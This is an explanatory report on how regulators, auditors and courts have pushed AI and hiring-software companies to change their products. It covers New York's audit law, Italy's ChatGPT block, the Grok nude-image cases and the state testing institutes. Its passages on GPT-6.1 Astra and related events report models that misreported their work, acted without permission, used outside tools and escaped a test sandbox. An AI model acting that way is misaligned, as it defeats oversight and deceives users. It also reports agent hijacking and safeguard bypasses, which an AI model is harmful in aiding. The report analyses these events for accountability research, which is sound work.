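### New York's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) went further than a voluntary standard by requiring audits of hiring software. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must have an independent auditor examine the tool for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, with fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

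The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex and each racial or ethnic group by dividing its pass rate by that of the group with the highest rate, as in the four-fifths rule. If groups A and B in the earlier example were men and women, the repaired tool would have an impact ratio of 0.75 for women. The employer would have to publish that number but could keep using the tool, because the city set no minimum. Legislators hoped that publicity, applicants' choices and the risk of discrimination lawsuits would push employers towards fairer tools.

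For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers trained 155 students at Cornell University to look for these documents as a determined job applicant would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit report.

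The researchers could not establish that any of the 95% of employers had broken the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence. Suppose two employers use identical software. One gives the software's score a weight of 40% and a written test and references 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other gives the test 40% and the score and references 30% each, so it doesn't. Their job advertisements look the same, so an outsider can't tell which employer needs an audit.

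The researchers called this *null compliance*, meaning that nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing report is a violation. They listed seven possible explanations for a missing report, including that the employer might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, might have decided that its tool fell outside the rules, or might have posted the report somewhere hard to find. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them.

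Another possible explanation is that employers hid bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a related study believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. Several knew of clients who had paid for an audit and then not published it. One employer in New York took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool.

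An employer with a bad result had good reason to hide it. Publishing a low ratio gives plaintiffs evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which can cost far more than the largest possible fine for a single continuing violation, $547,500 a year ($1,500 × 365). Employers with the worst tools were therefore safer not publishing, and the law put the most pressure on those honest enough to publish.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later gathered 44 published reports covering 116 audits. The collection is useful to researchers, but it cannot show whether hiring became fairer, because nobody knows how many tools are missing from it.

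Some employers did change their hiring practices. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that some had avoided the tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing the law. One company told the Cornell researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Avoiding the tools helps applicants only if the people who replaced the software are less biased, and no law requires an audit of those people.

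### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints from the public. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

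The department had also examined 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the data and methods, the auditors' independence and whether the companies had posted the results properly, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Neither review would have covered a company that ignored the law completely, because all 32 companies had published audits.

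The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do much more than answer complaints. Its reply is not very reassuring, because it had missed most of the potential violations in its own reviews. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and agreed to use city technologists and demonstrations of the tools in its reviews. But it declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. It also would not commit to investigating all 17 potential violations.

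The department has since become more aggressive. Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over in 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased its budget and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among the department's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. If the department investigates employers that haven't published audits as well as those that have, it could remove some of the uncertainty that *Null Compliance* described. It could not order an employer to fix a biased tool under Local Law 144, which requires only an audit, a summary and a notice.

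### Who pays the auditor

The employers in New York choose and pay their own auditors, as do companies that seek ISO certificates. An auditor who reports too many faults risks losing the client to a more forgiving competitor.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) measured how much this matters through an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change the arrangement for a random half of 473 factories.

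Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

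The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much the source of payment alone mattered. The factories also knew that the regulator could punish or close them once it had accurate figures. The evidence is still unusually strong because factories were chosen at random to get the new system, whereas companies in the Californian and American studies chose whether to adopt a standard.

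For AI, Stein and colleagues suggest a similar design in which auditors are assigned from a pool according to their expertise. They also recommend funding public testing bodies with a mix of public money and industry fees. Existing rules for certifiers are less strict. General ISO rules bar certification bodies from selling advice on management systems, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier.

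An independent auditor also needs access to the tool it audits. Most employers in New York rent their hiring software from another company, and usually neither the employer nor its auditor can see the model's code or training data. The auditor can calculate how often each group passes but may be unable to find out why. City officials applied the law to employers because many software companies are outside their jurisdiction, so the law placed no duty on the company best able to repair the tool.

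Someone then has to act on the result. Under the ISO system, a certifier that finds a serious failure withholds the certificate until the company corrects it, and can suspend an existing one, but the public doesn't see the report. In New York the public can see the result, but the employer doesn't have to correct anything. The outside audits promised in the White House Accord go to a committee of the company's own board. Stein and colleagues recommend that AI laboratories decide before an audit what they will do for each possible result. For example, a laboratory might promise to delay a model by three months if testers get past its safeguards more than five times in 100 attempts. Executives would then find it harder to explain away a bad result just before a launch.

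### When adoption reaches the product

When a company needs only the certificate, it tends to adopt a standard only on paper. The customers of Christmann and Taylor's symbolic adopters did not look beyond the certificate. New York's employers could satisfy the law by publishing a number, or avoid doing even that by deciding that the law did not cover them. Standards had more effect when somebody outside the company measured the result and could penalize a bad one. In Gujarat, a regulator with accurate data filled this role.

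A large customer can have the same effect. The bank that buys the hiring tool could write into its contract that wrongful rejections must stay below 10%, that the bank may test the tool with applicants it chooses, and that it may leave if the tool fails. The maker's quarterly tests would then help the maker find faults before the bank did. Without such a contract, the same tests might only produce paperwork for the certifier.

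But the bank may not bother, because it has only 20 posts to fill and even the original tool leaves it 210 of the 300 qualified applicants to choose from. The 90 people who lose their chance of an interview are not the tool maker's customers, so they can't cancel.

In Europe, protecting rejected applicants will mostly be a job for regulators. The AI Act allows the maker of a hiring tool to assess its own compliance, without an outside auditor, before selling the tool. A company that follows EN 18286 will have a documented system for testing and correcting its product, and from December 2027 national authorities will be able to check whether that system works. They would need to test the tool itself, because they will learn little about the 90 rejected applicants from the documents alone.

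## What watchdogs have made AI companies do

Watchdogs have tested AI products, blocked them and threatened their makers with fines, and companies have since changed some of the products. The watchdogs may not have caused every change, because a company may have already been planning it, or may have feared a lawsuit or bad publicity more than the regulator.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced that OpenAI must immediately stop handling the personal data of people in Italy. ChatGPT cannot work without handling what its users type, so OpenAI closed it to Italian users. EU data protection law let the Garante issue the order before it had finished investigating. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, had no clear legal basis for training models on it, and did not check users' ages.

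In April the Garante published a list of demands with a deadline of 30 April. OpenAI met enough of them to reopen ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April. It explained how it trained its models on personal data, gave Europeans a form for objecting, and asked Italian users to confirm they were old enough. OpenAI would almost certainly not have made these changes that month without the order, because they came so quickly and matched the Garante's list so closely. OpenAI also gave users worldwide a setting to keep their conversations out of training. It may have been planning that anyway, since business customers wanted the same protection.

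The block did least to limit children's access. OpenAI asked new users for a date of birth, which a 12-year-old can make up. It did not announce a system for estimating users' ages until September 2025, weeks after parents sued the company over their teenage son's suicide.

The order also briefly disrupted programmers' work in Italy. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers there with programmers elsewhere in Europe and found that output in Italy fell by about half for two working days, then recovered. Use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose at the same time.

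In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, saying the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period. A court in Rome suspended the fine during the appeal and annulled it in March 2026. The temporary block had more effect than the fine because it cut OpenAI off from its Italian users until it complied, whereas the appeal let OpenAI put off paying.

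### Sexualised images made with Grok

On 29 December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added image editing to its chatbot Grok, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026). Grok is built into Musk's social network X, where users began asking it to undress people, including children, in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had generated at least 23,000 sexual images of children, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

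Governments reacted within days:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, asks X for an explanation |
| 9 January | X limits Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | X announces that Grok will stop editing photos of real people into revealing clothing |
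| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation |
| 26 March | An Amsterdam court orders xAI and X to stop producing such images |
| 11 June | Canada's privacy commissioner finds that the images broke privacy law |

X announced its main restriction nine days after Ofcom's letter, before any regulator reached a finding. It faced temporary blocks, official questions and worldwide disgust at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the decision. Malaysia and Indonesia restored access within about three weeks, after X gave them assurances.

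The restriction did not work reliably. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit images still on the Grok platform.

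### Ofcom and the limits of its powers

Britain's Online Safety Act applies mostly to what people share with one another or find through a search. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that its investigation could therefore cover Grok's pictures on X, but not the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app.

Ofcom has strong powers to collect evidence from X. It sent the company legally binding requests for information, and in February it announced that its researchers would spend two months testing X and Grok from Ofcom's own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert.

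Ofcom's evidence led X to make one clear repair. Ofcom found that accounts whose owners had not proved they were adults could, under certain conditions, still see pornography that X was supposed to hide from them. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), X closed the gap as soon as Ofcom raised it. X had left it open until then, so Ofcom very probably caused the repair. But the fault was unrelated to the reports about Grok that had prompted the case. In October Ofcom dropped the part of the investigation about children's access, without ruling on whether X had broken the law, to concentrate on illegal content, on which it had not yet issued even a provisional decision.

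X also promised Ofcom in May that it would review reports of illegal hate and terrorist content faster. By October it had met the agreed targets, but Ofcom was still worried about how well X removed such content.

If Ofcom finds a violation, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It can also ask a court to block a site in Britain, but only while the violation continues. Even a temporary court order needs about as much evidence as a full one, according to *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee. Griffiths suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order urgent interim action itself. The Garante used a power of this kind against ChatGPT.

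### The European Commission's undecided case

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to look for serious risks in their services and reduce them. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes an investigation into whether X did this for Grok, and whether it should have sent the Commission a special risk assessment before adding Grok's functions to its social network.

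Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites press reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. A law that relies on companies to describe their own risks works badly if a company can leave out its riskiest product.

The Commission can inspect X or impose interim measures while it investigates, as The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act* notes. It had already fined X €120 million in December 2025 over advertising transparency, researchers' access to data and other matters. But more than ten months after opening the Grok case, it had not reached a decision.

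Legislators finished first, and the EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make people in photographs appear undressed, began to apply on 2 December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs new rules when it has not enforced the old ones. The ban fills a gap because it applies to the AI tool itself, whether or not the tool belongs to a large social network, but someone will have to enforce it too.

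### The Dutch charity that went to court

Offlimits, a Dutch charity that fights online sexual abuse, sued because it thought the regulators were moving too slowly, according to Jahangir (2026) in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*. It won an injunction in Amsterdam less than three months after xAI launched the feature.

xAI argued that it could not prevent every abuse of its tools. Its lawyers also pointed to the safeguards it had tightened in January, as Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) reports. The judge saw "justified doubt" about whether those safeguards worked, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The order forbids the companies to make or distribute images that undress Dutch residents without their consent. It also bars X from offering Grok on the network for as long as people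 can misuse it in this way, and requires the companies to tell Offlimits in writing how they have complied.

Each company that disobeys must pay €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, so the penalty stops growing after 100 days. Offlimits, which won the case, argues that in practice the order applies worldwide, because Grok doesn't check where the person in a photograph lives. The images investigators found in June make a worldwide effect doubtful, but they don't show that xAI broke the order, which protects only people in the Netherlands.

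The injunction was faster than either regulator's case because the judge had to answer a narrower question. Ofcom and the Commission are examining how a whole company assesses and manages its risks. Offlimits only had to persuade the judge that Grok could probably still undress people in images, and that the victims could not wait for a full trial.

### The EU AI Office's first questions

The Commission's AI Office first used its enforcement powers in August 2026, the month it gained them. On 1 September, the Commission confirmed that it had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). Some questions concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others, about copyright and transparency, went mainly to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not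 published the required summaries of their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the companies when she spoke to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

The requests came after OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

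On 11 September a European Commission spokesman told AI companies to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and staffing of enforcement.

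In these first months the AI Office has mainly changed companies' paperwork. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. He takes the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to have their documents ready. Developers of the riskiest models had to answer extra questions. The law already required these documents, so some companies would have prepared them anyway, but a letter with a deadline probably made the slower ones hurry.

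The training-data summaries are supposed to be public, so anyone will soon be able to test the AI Office's influence by checking whether a company that had not published one before August has done so since. It will be harder to learn whether the safety questions led a company to change a model, because the answers are confidential.

National authorities, rather than the AI Office, will supervise most hiring tools. Yicai reported that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the EU's 27 countries had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact.

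### California's disclosure law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. It does not set how safe a model must be. A company that breaks these rules, or makes a materially false statement about its risks, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

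Most of the leading companies had already published frameworks, so the law mainly gave these documents legal force. Since 2026, a company that ignores its framework has risked a lawsuit as well as embarrassment. Large developers that had not kept their voluntary Seoul promise to publish a framework are now legally required to do so.

The first public dispute under the law came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, an American campaign group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with such strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. Before the law took effect, breaking the framework would only have been a broken promise. It can now bring a penalty, though a vague framework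 is still hard to enforce.

The law also lets a company weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This stops companies from abandoning commitments quietly, but it would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, because Anthropic announced and explained that decision.

The duty to report incidents covers only "critical safety incidents", which include a company losing control of a model in a way that kills or injures someone. If a model breaks into a website but hurts nobody, the company may not have to report it. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are confidential. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies. Until then, outsiders cannot count the reports or judge whether companies learned from them.

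### What the state testing institutes found

AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States can examine almost anything a company agrees to show them, including a model before its release, a version with the safeguards switched off, and the filters that block dangerous requests. They don't need permission to test models that anyone can download.

Their best-documented results date from 2025. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking AI agents could have taken control of the session and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, some of which led the company to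 change its software or retrain its filters. Anthropic also said it redesigned part of its safeguards after government testers found a general way to defeat them.

The institutes got companies to change their products without having any power to punish them. The companies would surely have fixed these flaws if they had found them themselves, so the institutes helped by finding them before an attacker did. Voluntary inspection is well suited to such flaws because they threaten the company's own customers and can be fixed without giving up a product. However, these accounts come from the companies, which choose which fixes to announce.

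A watchdog's finding has less effect when the company does not want it. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. DeepSeek had not asked for the test and was not accountable to the American government. The US commerce secretary used the results to promote American AI, which gave DeepSeek a reason to dismiss them. Sceptics who expect watchdogs to produce results that suit their governments could cite this episode, although the tests may have been accurate.

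The simulated supply-chain attacks in AISI's September 2026 evaluation of GPT-6 Astra point to a fault that matters more to third parties than to OpenAI's customers. OpenAI had launched the model earlier that month, so publishing the evaluation could not delay the release. There is no clear sign that OpenAI changed the model in response. The company may have received the results privately and acted on some of them, as it did in 2025, but AISI could not have forced it to.

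### An audit that named companies

Two researchers with no official position brought about a larger measured improvement. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that classifies people in photographs as men or women. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped by sex and skin tone. The software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ misclassified almost no lighter-skinned men, but between a fifth and a third of darker-skinned women.

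Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies the results before publishing them with the companies' names. In August 2018, Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
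| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions by the second test. In 2018 Amazon and Kairos were about as inaccurate as the named companies had been in 2017. If the whole industry had been improving without the audit, Amazon and Kairos should have done better, so the audit probably caused much of the named companies' improvement. But nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved from an even worse start. The named companies also knew how the researchers had tested them and could have prepared for those faces in particular.

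Amazon disputed the second audit, arguing that guessing a person's sex is a different task from recognising who they are. It kept selling facial recognition to the police until June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM withdrew its general-purpose facial recognition software the same month. The audits had shown that the technology was biased, but the protests made selling it to the police embarrassing. Some critics did not want greater accuracy, because they feared that software which recognised Black faces better would help the police watch Black people more closely.

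### OpenAI drops GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the day AISI published its evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the October launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to OpenAI's internal tests. No regulator had ordered it. If criticism alone can lead companies to cancel launches, supporters of self-regulation have a strong example.

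Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, told The Wall Street Journal that the model had missed the company's standard in tests of whether it follows people's intentions. It was more likely than its predecessor to misreport what it had and had not done, according to *消息称 OpenAI 取消发布 AI 模型 GPT‑6.1 Astra* (杨, 2026), which summarizes the Journal's report. It also continued tasks without the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this was risky.

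OpenAI was under pressure because its models had broken into other organisations' systems and Sam Altman had, two weeks earlier, publicly agreed with Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. But it also faced possible sanctions, since the Commission had just mentioned recalling models and the White House had frozen Anthropic's in June. The cancellation therefore cannot show what OpenAI would do if no government could punish it.

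OpenAI also had commercial reasons to cancel. A programmer who relies on an AI assistant will be angry if it claims to have tested code that it never ran. OpenAI also had other new products to sell. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before the cancellation. The invented company Alder cut corners because it stood to gain €20 million and risked only €4 million in damage to its reputation. If Alder already had a nearly equal model on sale, launching the new one early might gain it only €3 million, so it would take care even without a fine.

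OpenAI still deserves some credit for the decision. It gave up a major launch just before its annual developer conference, where it usually presents new products, and publicly admitted that its model was deceptive. That is better than brushing aside safety warnings, as its executives reportedly did earlier in the year. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would apply the same standard to a model it badly needed to sell. A harder test would be a model that works well for customers, endangers people who don't use it and has no substitute among OpenAI's other products.

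### How far the changes went

The cases differ in the power the watchdog used and in how deeply the company changed, from its statements to its procedures to its product.

| Case | Power used | What changed | Furthest level reached | Did the watchdog cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garante and ChatGPT | Temporary block | Privacy notices, a way to object, an age question | Product | Very probably |
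| Governments and Grok, January 2026 | Questions and temporary blocks | Limits on editing photos of real people | Product, unreliably | Partly |
| Ofcom and X's age checks | Binding questions | X closed a gap | Product | Very probably |
| Amsterdam court and Grok | Order with a daily penalty | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| EU AI Office | Binding questions | Companies prepared documents and answers | Procedures | Probably |
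| California's law | Duty to publish | Safety frameworks gained legal force | Procedures | Yes, though most frameworks already existed |
| AISI and CAISI, 2025 | Inspection with permission | Companies repaired security flaws and safeguards | Product | Very probably |
| *Gender Shades* | Publication | Fewer errors on darker-skinned women | Product | Probably |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None directly | OpenAI cancelled a launch | Product | Uncertain |

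Watchdogs have sometimes changed products even with weak powers, while strong powers have sometimes had little effect so far. The clearest successes began with a specific fault that the company could fix without losing much revenue. X lost little by hiding pornography from unverified accounts, and Microsoft improved its product by fixing the software. It is therefore hard to tell from these cases whether a watchdog could make a company withdraw a profitable model for a year.

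Supporters of binding law can cite the Garante, which got its changes by shutting ChatGPT out of the Italian market, and Grok, where xAI's own safeguards kept failing after the initial attention faded. But the same cases are also evidence against laws that work only through long investigations and final fines. OpenAI changed ChatGPT 20 months before the Garante fined it, and later got the fine annulled. Interim powers, which let regulators act before an investigation ends, matter most when the harm is quick, as when someone can turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude in seconds.

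Harm is missing from the table because hardly anyone has measured it. The estimate of 23,000 images covers only about 11 days after xAI launched the image-editing feature. An equally careful count from later in the year would show whether the restrictions protected children or sent users to other tools. Ofcom could repeat its tests of X and Grok every few months with the same prompts and publish how many get through. Helplines for victims could record which tool made each image, where they can tell. Without counts like these, nobody can tell whether the software changes X announced in January helped the people in the photographs.

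## Whether oversight quiets critics of AI companies

The charity Offlimits sued xAI to stop Grok from undressing people in images, so a reliable fix would have resolved most of its complaint. Companies sometimes respond to criticism by appointing outsiders to advise or judge them instead. Critics then have to work out whether the appointments will lead to fixes or only make the company look as if it is listening.

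### Ethics washing

*Ethics washing* is the charge that a company or government has created an ethics board, code or institute mainly to deflect regulation. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", which means exaggerating what a company does for the environment.

In April 2019 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger criticized a European Commission expert group he belonged to, saying that industry was using ethical debate to buy time and delay effective laws. The Commission had asked the group's 52 members to write ethics guidelines for AI, and by his count only four were ethicists. Metzinger had helped draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. After other members objected, the published guidelines called these "critical concerns" instead.

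If the guidelines delayed regulation, they did not delay it for long. Two years after they came out, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which bans social scoring but does not cover military weapons. Nobody knows whether the law would have come sooner without the guidelines.

An oversight body's weakness is poor evidence that its founder acted in bad faith, because a sincere founder may also create a weak one, perhaps from fear of lawsuits or uncertainty about what the body should do. Internal documents are much better evidence, but outsiders rarely see them unless a court orders their release. Lobbying is easier to observe. A company that cites its own ethics board as a reason to reject every proposed law probably values the board partly as protection against regulation, whereas one that opposes a single bill may just think the bill is bad.

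Critics can also ask for an easy improvement, such as letting the board publish its advice. A company that wants the advice has little reason to refuse, but one that wants only good publicity has a reason to, because the board might publish something embarrassing.

### Google's ethics council

In June 2018 Google published a set of AI principles after employees protested against its work on analysing drone footage for the Pentagon. On 26 March 2019 it announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The council was to meet four times that year.

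The council included Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, resigned from the council within days. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

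Google had some reason to want a conservative on the council, since a group that only one side of politics trusts will not reassure the other. But replacing James would not have answered the critics who objected to the council's limited powers. The members could not stop a project, and they would have learned little about a company with thousands of engineers from four meetings a year.

Google said it would find other ways to get outside opinions, but it did not replace the council. In February 2025, Google's principles were revised to remove the promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. An advisory council could not have prevented this, but its members could have publicly asked Google to explain it.

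### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook, now called Meta, created a much stronger body. Its Oversight Board began taking cases in October 2020 and mostly rules on what people may post on Meta's social networks. Meta put $130 million into a trust to pay for the board, so that the company could not cut off the money after a ruling it disliked. It promised another $150 million in 2022. Meta also chose the board's first four co-chairs, who helped the company choose the other members.

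Meta must follow the board's rulings to restore or remove individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The board's policy recommendations are advisory, but Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

In a video on Facebook, Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. In June 2023 Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

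In December 2025 the board reported that Meta had consistently followed its rulings on posts and had adopted 75% of its more than 300 recommendations. The 75% figure may overstate how much Meta has conceded, because it counts every recommendation equally. A company that accepts 75 easy recommendations and rejects 25 difficult ones scores 75% without giving up anything important.

Some of the Oversight Board's advice changed Meta's products. In February 2024 the board called Meta's rule on manipulated media incoherent because it covered only videos altered by AI to show people saying things they had not said. Two months later Meta announced it would label a much wider range of AI-made images, sound and video. Meta made a bigger change in January 2025, when it ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board criticised Meta that April for acting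 hastily, but could not reverse the decision.

Meta's Oversight Board did not quiet the company's best-known critics. In September 2020, before the board had heard a case, a group of academics, journalists and civil rights leaders formed a rival group called the Real Facebook Oversight Board. They objected that the official board's scope was too narrow and that it would do nothing about the coming US election. Ordinary users can now appeal to the official board, but most get no ruling, because they submit hundreds of thousands of appeals a year and the board publishes decisions on only a few dozen.

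### Critics of the White House Accord

President Trump praised six AI companies' "tremendous self-policing" on the day they signed the White House Accord (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He also said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise".

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, had said two weeks earlier in Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) that effective outside testing would need measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed safety checks, a duty to fix faults, and clear responsibilities. Without these, she feared, evaluations could become a "checkbox exercise". The accord did assign responsibilities, but it lets companies keep failures private and has no penalty for leaving faults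 unrepaired, so critics who shared Bogen's concerns still had most of them after the signing.

Other critics kept objecting too. Austin complained that a handful of executives and officials were making decisions about AI in private meetings, without political accountability. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported the launch of Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

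Some of the harshest criticism came from people who had worked at the companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

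Public opinion was also unfavourable. In AP-NORC's poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (8 October 2026), 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation, and a Quinnipiac poll in which 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down.

These events do not prove that the accord failed to calm anyone. Coxon resigned before the companies signed it, and pollsters may have done some of their interviews before then. The public was also reacting to news that OpenAI's models had broken into other organisations' systems.

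Complaints can rise after the accord even if the accord reduced them. Suppose critics published 40 complaints about AI companies in September and 60 in October. If the hacking news alone would have raised October's total to 90, the accord prevented 30 complaints. A researcher could better judge the accord's effect by asking critics which of their demands it had met.

The critics' demands are better evidence of whether the accord quieted them than the number of complaints is. Many critics wanted outsiders to have power over the companies. The accord gave outsiders none, so it is unsurprising that these critics kept complaining, however the accord affected the total number of complaints.

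### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees.

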